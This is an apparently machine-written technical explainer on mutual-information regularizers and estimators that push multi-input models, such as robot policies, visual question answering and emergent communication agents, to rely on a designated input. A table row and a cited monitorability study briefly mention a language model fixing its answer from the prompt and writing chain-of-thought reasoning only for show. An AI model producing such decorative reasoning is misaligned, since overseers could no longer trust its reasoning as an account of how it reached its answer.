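# Information-theoretic regularizers that make a model use a designated input

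## Why models ignore inputs, and the quantities used to measure it

Many machine-learning models take more than one input, such as an X-ray and a question about it for a medical question-answering system, or a camera view and a written instruction for a robot controller. During training, such a model often learns to produce the right output from whichever input makes that easiest, and the input its designers meant it to use has little or no effect. Information-theoretic regularizers are terms that engineers add to the training objective to correct this. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to either raise the output's dependence on the intended input or lower its dependence on something else.

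### A robot policy that works without its instructions

OpenVLA-OFT is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. One of its standard tests is LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the arm must pick up a named object, such as a can of soup, and put it in a basket. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the model succeeds in 98.4% of attempts with the instruction and 98.2% with the instruction deleted. When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, the model succeeded at the new task in 0.0% of attempts and carried out the old one in 97.6%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports that the arm made nearly the same movement when "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" was replaced with "fdsgfdsgsd".

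Ordinary training does not discourage a model from ignoring an input. The training loss is low whenever the model's output matches the human demonstrator's movement, regardless of which inputs the model used. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has only one task, so the image alone determines what to do. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a policy without instructions. It scored 99.6% on LIBERO-Object, compared with 98.8% for the same architecture with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8%, about what choosing a task at random would give, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

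The scene in LIBERO-Object is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. Every training star is at the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon is in one of the other two corners, and the network learns to classify by position. When the shapes are moved, it does no better than chance. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because position predicts the label there too.

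### The cases, in one notation

D is the designated input, which the designers intend the output to depend on, and R is the competing input, everything else the model receives. O is the model's output and Y is the correct label. T is an internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes between input and output. B is a nuisance attribute, a property of the data that the output should not depend on, such as the length of a text or a person's sex. For the robot arm, D is the instruction, R is the camera view, O is the movement the model produces and Y is the demonstrated movement.

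The same structure recurs in settings that otherwise have little in common.

| Setting | D | R | O | How a model can do without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | image | question | answer | give the usual answer to a question worded that way |
| Robot control | instruction | camera view | movement | do the task that usually goes with the scene |
| Reward models | prompt | response | score | score the response's general polish, whatever the prompt was |
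| Chain of thought | reasoning | prompt | final answer | settle the answer from the prompt and write the reasoning for show |
| Learning from examples | example set | query | label for the query | recall the query's label from training |

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score responses to prompts, and its scores serve as the reward for further training. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer. In the last row, the model must use a few labelled examples that define a task to label a new item.

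### Measuring dependence in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known.

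The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly a forecast q fits outcomes that really follow p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of its arguments matters. If a coin is fair and the forecast is 90% heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits per toss, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is 50%, it is 0.53 bits. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for models that output probabilities, is the entropy of the label given the inputs plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy doesn't depend on the model.

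Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another:

I(O;D) = H(O) − H(O|D).

The mutual information between O and D equals the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero only when they are independent. Suppose D is a fair coin flip and O is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The report's entropy is 1 bit, which falls to 0.47 bits once the result of the flip is known, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

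Conditional mutual information counts only what D adds to R:

I(O;D|R) = H(O|R) − H(O|D,R).

Suppose D is the result of a fair coin flip, R is a perfect photograph of it, and O is a correct report of the result. Then I(O;D) is 1 bit, but I(O;D|R) is 0 because the photograph already determines the report. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If D and R are independent fair coin flips and O states whether they match, I(O;D) is 0 and I(O;D|R) is 1 bit. In the photograph example, both values are the same whether the reporter looked at the coin or the photograph, so measuring dependence on an input does not necessarily show whether the input was used.

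The data processing inequality states that processing cannot create information. If a network computes T from D, and then O from T alone,

I(O;D) ≤ I(T;D).

Let T be a copy of a fair coin flip with a 10% chance of error, and O a copy of T with another, independent 10% chance of error. T carries 0.53 bits about the flip. O is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from O alone can carry more. The inequality also makes it worthwhile to remove unwanted information from a representation: if T holds no information about B, neither does anything the network computes from T alone.

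### What it costs a model to ignore an input

A model that reads both inputs can bring its cross-entropy loss down to H(Y|D,R) and no further. The floor for a model that never reads D is H(Y|R). The gap between the two floors is

H(Y|R) − H(Y|D,R) = I(Y;D|R),

so conditional mutual information is exactly the price, per training example, of ignoring the designated input. Where that price is near zero, ordinary training has almost no reason to prefer the intended solution.

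Two things can make I(Y;D|R) small. One is that R nearly determines D, since I(Y;D|R) cannot exceed H(D|R). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for robots. A demonstration contains many camera frames and one instruction, and similar frames seldom appear under different instructions, so the instruction is nearly predictable from the frame. If H(D|R) is at most some small ε, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy overall. For example, if 95% of demonstrations in a scene open a drawer and 5% close it, ignoring the instruction there adds at most 0.29 bits to the loss. In LIBERO-Object the added loss is close to zero, and in LIBERO-Goal, if the ten tasks are equally common, H(D|R) is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The instruction-blind policy's success rates, 99.6% on LIBERO-Object and 9.8% on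 LIBERO-Goal, are consistent with these figures.

The evidence is less clear for larger and more varied robot datasets. Lian and colleagues trained on two such datasets and found a loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. The policy trained without instructions then scored near 0% in an unfamiliar simulator.

Ignoring D also does little harm to a model's predictions when R gives away the answer, because I(Y;D|R) cannot exceed H(Y|R) either when the label has finitely many values. This is the usual problem with questions about images. A question never determines the image, so H(D|R) is large, but its wording may determine the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model of 3 billion parameters on the questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with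 the images removed. On held-out questions it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Four leading commercial models, tested on six other benchmarks without the images, kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Answers are harder to guess in some datasets. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answer only about 1–9% of questions correctly without the image.

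Ignoring D raises the loss only slightly, which explains why a model can ignore it but not why training so often produces a model that does. *APT* (2026) restates the robot argument and adds that a policy that ignores the instruction is simpler, and that gradient descent tends toward the simpler solution when the action network starts untrained. This is plausible, but the derivation establishes only that the two solutions have nearly equal loss, not that gradient descent favours the simpler one. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) provides better support. It analyses a linear model in a setting where the intended feature fully determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. Ordinary training still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, because minimizing cross-entropy favours solutions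 that separate the classes by a wide margin.

Models do follow their instructions in some scenes. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave eight robot models the wrong task's instruction in the scene shared by all LIBERO-Goal tasks. The models carried out the instructed task in 75.8–98.8% of attempts and never the listed task. With an empty instruction, they all scored under 10%. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one of the eight, SmolVLA, in LIBERO-Object scenes, where it went to the location from the scene's original task despite a new request. Whether a model ignores D thus depends on how much D helped predict the action in that scene's training data. Zhang and colleagues also found a different failure in the π family of models, whose output depends on D but who mostly responded to the new instruction by reaching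 for the spot where the requested object stood in training, and so missed the object.

### Regularizers and the three levers

A regularizer is a term added to the training loss to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, or nearly so. Training then minimizes

L = L_task + β L_reg,

where the weight β sets the rate of exchange between the two. Suppose one solution has a task loss of 0.30 and a regularizer value of 0.5, and another has 0.32 and 0.1. With β = 0.01 the totals are 0.305 and 0.321, and training prefers the first. With β = 0.1 they are 0.35 and 0.33, and it prefers the second. A β that is too large buys a better regularizer value with wrong answers.

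Mutual information enters this formula in three ways.

To reward information from D, engineers lower the loss by however much the output reveals about D beyond what R already reveals:

L = L_task − β I(O;D|R).

To remove information about B, they penalize whatever the internal representation retains about the nuisance attribute:

L = L_task + β I(T;B).

To limit information from R, they penalize how much the representation computed from the competing input keeps of it:

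L = L_task + β I(T;R).

Lian and colleagues reward information from the instruction, with β = 0.1. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a language model's reasoning. It takes the prompt as R and adds an estimate of I(O;D|R) to the reward for solving the task. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images and text, so training uses estimates or variational bounds, which are computable quantities that lie above or below the true value.

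On the training data, I(O;D|R) cannot exceed H(D|R), however well the model reads its instructions. Lian and colleagues present this limit as the reason ordinary imitation fails and their extra term is necessary, but it also limits how much information from D the extra term can reward. If the scene completely determines the instruction, H(D|R) is zero and the term has nothing to reward. If the scene leaves some uncertainty about the instruction, the term can decide between models that otherwise score almost equally. Data with more varied instructions per scene would raise the limit.

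Limiting information works only if the penalty falls on the right input. The older information bottleneck method penalizes the information T retains about the whole input, balanced against how well T predicts Y. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) added a small white patch to every even number in a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to tell odd from even. An upper bound on the information T held about the image rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network came to rely on the patch. Encoding a shortcut takes little information, so a penalty on the whole input can favour the shortcut it should discourage.

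Applying the penalty to R has the opposite effect. Blurring the photograph of the coin until it is blank raises the information that the coin adds about the correct report from 0 to 1 bit, so degrading R can make D worth reading. Xu and colleagues claim the reverse, that replacing R with a processed version of it can only lower the conditional mutual information, and they cite the data processing inequality. That inequality does not cover the conditioning variable, and the blurred photograph is a counterexample to their claim.

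## The difference between depending on an input and using it

An output can relate to the designated input in four easily confused ways, and a regularizer that strengthens one may leave the others unchanged.

Marginal dependence is I(O;D), and conditional dependence is I(O;D|R). Both are statistics of a dataset, so anyone with a complete record of inputs and outputs can calculate them without knowing how the model works.

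A model causally uses D if changing D while holding R fixed changes the output, or its probability distribution, for at least some values of R. The direct test is a swap test, in which an experimenter replaces or masks one input, leaves the others alone and checks whether the output changes.

Usable information measures how much D helps a predictor with limited abilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defined it because mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

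### Three examples in bits

Let the designated input D be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let a second input R be a copy of D that is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose a model's output O is always equal to R. O matches D in 90% of cases, so I(O;D) is 0.53 bits. But R determines O, so I(O;D|R) is zero, and changing D while R stays the same has no effect on O. A regularizer that rewarded I(O;D) would therefore reward this model even though it uses R instead of D.

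Let D and R be independent fair coin flips, and let the output O be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. As in the previous section's coin example, I(O;D) is zero and I(O;D|R) is 1 bit. Flipping D always flips O, yet a reward for I(O;D) would be zero for this model.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the exclusive-or to warn against treating conditional mutual information as the amount that came from D. By symmetry, I(O;R|D) is also 1 bit, so the single bit of uncertainty about O would seem to come entirely from D and entirely from R. In fact it comes from the two together. They divide what two inputs tell about an output into a redundant part that either input supplies, a part unique to each input, and a synergistic part that only the combination supplies. Then

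I(O;D) = unique to D + redundant,

I(O;D|R) = unique to D + synergistic.

Conditioning on R thus removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. This suits most models in this field, because their designers want the synergy. For example, an instruction to pick up the soup determines a movement only in combination with a view of where the soup is.

In the third example, the bits D and R are always equal, so R reveals D as the photograph revealed the coin flip. One model outputs D and another outputs R. For both, I(O;D) is 1 bit and I(O;D|R) is zero, as it would be for any other model. A swap test distinguishes the models. If the experimenter sets D to 1 and R to 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. On the original data, both models produce the same joint distribution of D, R and O, so no statistic of that distribution could have separated them. James and Crutchfield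 (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, argue more generally that information measures of this kind are inadequate for discovering causal relations.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose a measure that works like a swap test and gives an answer in bits. They picture each input as a wire. To measure the influence of D, they cut its wire and feed the open end a value d′ drawn from D's overall distribution, regardless of R. With a dataset, shuffling the column of D values does this. Causal strength is the average KL divergence between the output probabilities with the wire intact and those with it cut:

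C(D→O) = Σ p(d,r,o) log₂ [ p(o|d,r) / Σ p(d′) p(o|d′,r) ],

where the inner sum runs over d′. For the examples above and some variants, the values in bits are as follows.

| Inputs | Output | Marginal dependence | Conditional dependence | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R copies D with 10% error | R | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| R copies D with 10% error | D | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| D and R independent | exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 |
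| R always equals D | R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R always equals D | D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R always equals D | exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the output is 0 in every example, so it has no mutual information with anything, but altering D alone would change it.

Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength equals I(O;D|R) plus a second term that is never negative and is zero when D and R are independent. For the model that outputs D, the two terms are 0.47 and 0.53 bits when R is wrong 10% of the time, 0.08 and 0.92 bits when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 0 and 1 bits when it is never wrong. The model is the same in all three cases. So if the output depends only on D, R and independent chance, the model must use D when I(O;D|R) is positive, but may still use D when it is zero.

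### The limit set by the training data

The third example is the extreme case of a general bound. The joint uncertainty about O and D, given R, can be expanded in either order:

H(O,D|R) = H(D|R) + H(O|D,R) = H(O|R) + H(D|O,R).

Rearranging gives

H(O|R) − H(O|D,R) = H(D|R) − H(D|O,R).

The left side is I(O;D|R). If D takes discrete values, as a written instruction does, H(D|O,R) cannot be negative, and therefore

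I(O;D|R) ≤ H(D|R).

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues use this derivation to show how little a robot policy loses by ignoring its instructions. The same derivation also limits what a regularizer can do about this. When R determines D exactly, the argument is as follows.

1. In the training data, some rule g gives D from R, so that D = g(R) in every example.
2. Take any model f(D,R) that uses D. A second model, f(g(R),R), works out what D must be from R and never reads D.
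3. The two models give the same output on every training example.
4. The task loss and the regularizer depend on a model only through its outputs on the training examples.
5. The two models therefore have the same total loss, whatever the weight β.

The conclusion applies to every regularizer that meets the fourth premise, whether or not it involves mutual information. A penalty on the network's weights may not meet that premise, because the penalty can differ between the two models. So can a reward for sensitivity to small changes in D, though measuring that sensitivity amounts to trying inputs that are not in the data. The second premise can also fail if the network being trained cannot compute g.

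If D is nearly but not fully predictable from R, a reward for I(O;D|R) with weight β can give a model that uses D an advantage of at most β H(D|R). For the drawer that 95% of demonstrations open, H(D|R) is about 0.29 bits, so a β of 0.1 limits the advantage to about 0.029 bits.

The bound also applies to each scene separately, and an average over the dataset can hide scenes where it is zero. If half the scenes come with four equally common instructions and half with only one, H(D|R) averages 1 bit, but in the second half the term is zero whatever the model does. Reliance on language in robot models can be similarly uneven. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that translating the instructions into other languages cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.9% to between 6% and 15%, while translating them into French or Spanish on LIBERO-Object lowered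 success by less than one percentage point.

### New data and interventions

One remedy is to collect examples that break the rule g. With two possible instructions per scene, H(D|R) is 0.08 bits if 1% of examples use the less common one, 0.29 bits at 5% and 1 bit at 50%, so the first few exceptions raise the limit fastest. New demonstrations also come with correct labels, so if the correct action differs between the two instructions, I(Y;D|R) rises too, and the ordinary task loss begins to penalize a model that ignores D. With enough such data, the regularizer may be unnecessary.

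The other remedy is to intervene on the inputs by pairing each R with a D from a different example and computing the regularizer on these shuffled pairs. Shuffling makes D and R independent, so the second term in the formula of Janzing and colleagues vanishes and I(O;D|R) equals causal strength. In the third example, the model that outputs D would now score 1 bit and the model that outputs R would score 0. Janzing and colleagues point out that observational data cannot show how a mechanism responds to input combinations that never occur. That is a serious obstacle in medicine or economics, but engineers can run a neural network on any combination.

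Shuffled pairs have no correct labels, however, so the regularizer rewards a change in the output whether or not it is correct. Suppose every scene contains the same three objects in one of three arrangements, and in training each arrangement always comes with a request for one particular object. A model could fetch the right object in every training example but, whenever the request did not match the arrangement, fetch the object that was neither requested nor usual for that arrangement. On shuffled pairs its output would change with every change of instruction, reaching the maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and it would be wrong on every mismatched pair. Swap tests have the same limitation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) corrupted the instructions given to two robot models, and they note that their experiments establish whether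 language influences the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly".

Xu, Zhu and colleagues instead train a policy on images alone, freeze it, and then train additional layers that read the instruction, generally on a half of the data that they kept out of the first stage. They argue that the remaining loss forces the network to use the instruction, but this does not follow, because the additional layers also receive image features, weighted by how well each matches the instruction, and the loss could fall through better use of the image. And if the frozen policy's representation identifies the instruction that usually goes with the scene, reading the instruction still adds nothing. Their practical advice fits the bound better than their argument does. They say that the second stage needs diverse instructions, and where the fine-tuning data lack that diversity, they recommend learning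 to follow language beforehand on other data.

### What a limited model can extract

An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is nearly worthless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues capture the difference by specifying a family V of predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design. H_V(Y|D) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from D, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without D. The usable information is

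I_V(D→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|D).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V, the family of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. With smaller families, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message, so the data processing inequality does not hold. The measure is also asymmetric. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input gives much more usable information about its output than the output gives about the input.

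"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" includes an experiment on videos of handwritten digits moving by fixed rules. Any two frames of such a video have the same mutual information, however far apart they are. But usable information, measured with an image-predicting network as the model family V, tended to fall as the frames got farther apart, and the order of frames less than nine apart could be recovered.

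The conditional form, which Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use to compare networks, is

I_V(D→Y|R) = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|D,R).

With V as the set of functions that a given network can learn, this quantity measures how much worse that network does when it ignores D. It can be much higher than I(Y;D|R). If the camera view contained the instruction in cipher, H(D|R) would be zero, but a robot policy could not compute g and would have to read the instruction. More realistically, the scene may reveal the task only through a small detail that a weak vision system misses. Almudévar and Ortega stress that these quantities depend on capacity, so that two representations may look different to a limited observer and identical to a more powerful one. A larger model may therefore not need an input that a smaller one does. *Towards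 More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on artificial agents that develop their own language, describes such a case, where sufficiently large networks memorized their environment and solved the task without using the language.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, because the choice of V limits what there is to find. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples is off by no more than

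4ℜ + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where ℜ measures how easily V can fit random noise. The guarantee can be loose. With B = 5 nats, 10,000 examples and 98% confidence, the second term alone is 0.30 nats, and reducing it to 0.03 takes a million examples.

The guarantee also applies only to the chosen family of predictors, V. On three datasets common in fairness research, when representations were trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of network, other types could usually extract more of it. A low value therefore means that the predictors in V cannot find the information, but a different network might.

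### Messages that carry information but have no effect

Researchers studying emergent communication give artificial agents a shared task and a channel for sending symbols, and reward them for success without specifying what the symbols mean. For the agent that receives a message, the message is D and everything else it observes is R. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. They found positive signalling without positive listening.

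Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play games. In each round, both agents saw a new random table of payoffs, sent each other one symbol, and then chose actions at the same time. In the smallest games, with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20 nats, against 0.001 for random messages, so the agents appeared to be announcing their intentions. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, throughout training, the mutual information was still 0.20 nats and the agents earned the same reward. They also tried every possible message with trained agents in 1,000 test games. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

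The messages were informative because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. When separate networks chose the message and the action, the figure fell to 0.03. The receivers had little to gain from the messages because they could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoff table alone, so D was mostly redundant with R.

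A player can also use a message without its actions showing any marginal dependence on that message. Suppose one player always announces its action truthfully and the other always plays the best response. The best response depends on the payoff table, so over many random tables each announcement is followed by each response equally often, and the mutual information between them is zero. The same thing happens in the exclusive-or example.

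Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message and observing the response. They caution against blanking the channel after training, because the network may fail on the unfamiliar input even if the real messages held nothing useful. Inspecting the weights is not enough either, because the weights on the ignored messages were about as large as those on the payoff table.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned positive listening into a training term. Alongside the receiver's policy p(o|d,r), they train a second predictor p̄(o|r) that sees zeros in place of the messages and learns to match the policy on average. The KL divergence between the two, averaged over the data, estimates I(O;D|R). They found training more stable with the sum of absolute differences, so the listening loss is

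L_listen = −Σ |p(o|d,r) − p̄(o|r)|,

where the sum runs over the possible actions.

In their simpler task, each of two agents sees a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of the digits. The listener's own digit leaves ten possible sums, so without communication it can be right only 10% of the time. The agents learned to communicate in none of the 50 runs with no additional term, but in 88% of runs with the listening loss. With a signalling loss instead, which rewards mutual information between the speaker's messages and its observations, they learned in 98% of runs, and with both losses, in all of them. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener had no effect. Eccles and colleagues' explanation is that a speaker can maximize its influence with messages unrelated to what it sees.

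The listening loss succeeded here because the task needed the message. Once the speaker's symbols identify its digit, they give the listener up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information, and using them increases the task reward. Getting started was the hard part, because listening to random symbols is useless and so is speaking to an agent that ignores them. Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of making actions depend on messages hurt performance, so they do not expect the loss to produce good communication directly. They rely on training with the task reward to find a useful dependence once the agents begin to respond.

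Their harder task, Treasure Hunt, has one agent that can easily locate treasure in a set of tunnels but cannot reach it, and another that can reach it but sees only its immediate surroundings. Useful communication developed in 28% of runs with neither loss, 64% with the listening loss, 84% with the signalling loss and 94% with both. To check that the messages had the intended effect, they took over the channel in a typical run and repeatedly sent the symbol most associated with one tunnel. The second agent reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the channel alone.

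## How mutual information becomes a training loss

The mutual information between a representation T and a nuisance attribute B is the average of a log ratio:

I(T;B) = E_pairs[ log ( p(b|t) / p(b) ) ].

E_pairs is the average over values of T and B that occur together in the data. E_shuffled is the average after pairing each t with the b of a randomly chosen example, which makes T and B independent.

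Counting gives p(b|t) for coin flips but fails for images and text, because a network seldom produces exactly the same representation twice. In a table of 10,000 images, each t would appear once, next to a single b, so T would seem to determine B completely and the table would give I(T;B) = H(B), even for a randomly assigned attribute. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) say in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that exact computation is possible when all the variables are discrete or when they are jointly Gaussian, but they consider both cases too restrictive for deep networks. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that mutual information is hard to derive on paper even for simple distributions.

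Engineers therefore train with bounds they can compute from samples. Most of these bounds need a critic, an auxiliary network that either predicts one variable from the other or scores how well a pair of values fits together.

### Bounds from below

The Barber–Agakov bound uses a critic q(b|t) that predicts the attribute from the representation:

I(T;B) ≥ H(B) + E_pairs[ log q(b|t) ].

The two sides of the bound differ by the average KL divergence from the true p(b|t) to the critic's prediction. A KL divergence is never negative, so a poor critic can only make the estimate too low. If B has an entropy of 1 bit and the critic's average log loss is 0.6 bits, T contains at least 0.4 bits of information about B. The same formula applies with the label Y in place of B. H(Y) does not depend on the model, so ordinary training, which lowers the cross-entropy, already raises a lower bound on I(T;Y).

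This works well for an attribute with a few possible values. If the second variable is an image, its entropy is unknown and the critic would have to spread probability over every possible image. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how to avoid both problems with a critic f(t,b) that only gives each pair a score. They turn the scores into a prediction,

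q(b|t) = p(b) e^f(t,b) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is the average of e^f(t,b) over p(b), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the Barber–Agakov bound cancels H(B) and leaves E_pairs[f] − E[log Z(t)]. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so moving the logarithm outside gives a slightly lower value, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(T;B) ≥ E_pairs[f] − log E_shuffled[e^f].

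The best possible critic is log p(b|t)/p(b), plus any constant. In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) used a neural network for f and called the method MINE. In each step they draw a batch of true pairs, shuffle one column to get independent pairs, and adjust f to raise the bound. But a value computed from a batch is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the logarithm of a batch average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average, and subtracting it inflates the result. Poole and colleagues therefore describe such estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds. The same effect biases the gradients. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch average with a moving average over many batches.

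The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm using the fact that log z never exceeds z/e:

I(T;B) ≥ E_pairs[f] − E_shuffled[e^(f−1)].

A batch now gives an unbiased estimate, but for any fixed critic the bound is no tighter than Donsker–Varadhan. The critic must also learn the correct additive constant, since its only optimum is 1 + log[p(b|t)/p(b)]. Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the true mutual information under either bound.

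InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced, turns the problem into multiple choice. The critic sees one t together with all K values of b in the batch and learns to pick out the b that belongs to it:

I(T;B) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log ( e^f(tᵢ,bᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(tᵢ,bⱼ) ) ) ].

Poole and colleagues showed that the approximation in the original derivation was unnecessary. The score of the true pair appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the bound cannot exceed log K. The bound usually falls short of the mutual information even when log K is large enough. Suppose B takes four equally common values and T is an exact copy of it. Mutual information and log₂ 4 are both 2 bits, but a perfect critic with batches of four reaches only 1.32 bits on average, because other examples in the batch often share the same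 value. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortfall to the fact that InfoNCE, at its best, equals a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which approaches mutual information only as the batch grows. The paper also states that InfoNCE cannot exceed 1.19 bits when the mutual information is 2 bits and K is 4, but the example above is a counterexample.

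To bound a conditional quantity such as I(O;D|R), one also gives the critic R and shuffles D only among cases with the same R.

### A bound from above

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

I(T;B) ≤ E_pairs[ log p(b|t) ] − E_shuffled[ log p(b|t) ].

The right-hand side measures how much better the true conditional distribution predicts real pairs than shuffled ones. Subtracting the mutual information from it leaves E[log p(b)] − E_shuffled[log p(b|t)], which is never negative, again because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

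The proof requires the true p(b|t), which is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues substitute a critic q(b|t) trained to predict the attribute. The resulting estimate is an upper bound if the joint distribution p(t)q(b|t) is at least as close in KL divergence to the distribution of true pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. Otherwise, the estimate can fall below the mutual information, but by less than the critic's average KL error. A critic that ignores t predicts true and shuffled pairs equally well, so it gives an estimate of zero however much T reveals about B.

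The coin copy with a 10% chance of error illustrates the bounds. If B is the flip and T is the copy, I(T;B) is 0.53 bits. In the table, the ideal critic for each bound is based on the true ratio, with a match nine times as likely as a mismatch. The underconfident critic uses a ratio of only two, so its scores f are log 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

| Bound | What the critic learns | Side | Ideal critic (bits) | Underconfident critic (bits) |
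|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | to predict b from t | below | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | log density ratio, plus any constant | below | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| NWJ | log density ratio plus 1 | below | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| InfoNCE, batches of four | which b belongs to t | below | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| CLUB | to predict b from t | above, if the critic is accurate enough | 1.27 | 0.40 |

With the ideal critic, CLUB exceeds even the coin's 1-bit entropy, so it can be a very loose upper bound. It falls below the true mutual information when the critic is underconfident. In this example, it is an upper bound only if the critic gives a match a probability of at least about 72%.

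### Matching the bound to the direction of training

A regularizer that raises mutual information should use a lower bound, and one that reduces it should use an upper bound. For example, if training raises a lower bound to 0.4 bits, the true value is at least 0.4 bits. Raising an upper bound or reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true value moves with it, because training can change only the gap between the two.

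Suppose engineers try to remove an attribute B from T by minimizing the Barber–Agakov bound. The bound falls if T loses information about B, but also if T holds that information in a form the critic cannot decode. For example, T could consist of a random bit and the exclusive-or of that bit with B. Together the two bits determine B, so I(T;B) is 1 bit. But a logistic-regression critic can only add up evidence from each bit separately, so it does no better than chance and the bound is zero.

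Belghazi and colleagues nevertheless use a lower bound for minimizing as well as maximizing. They argue that the highest value any critic can reach equals the mutual information, so minimizing that value minimizes the mutual information. In practice, this depends on a critic that is powerful enough and keeps up with the model as the model changes.

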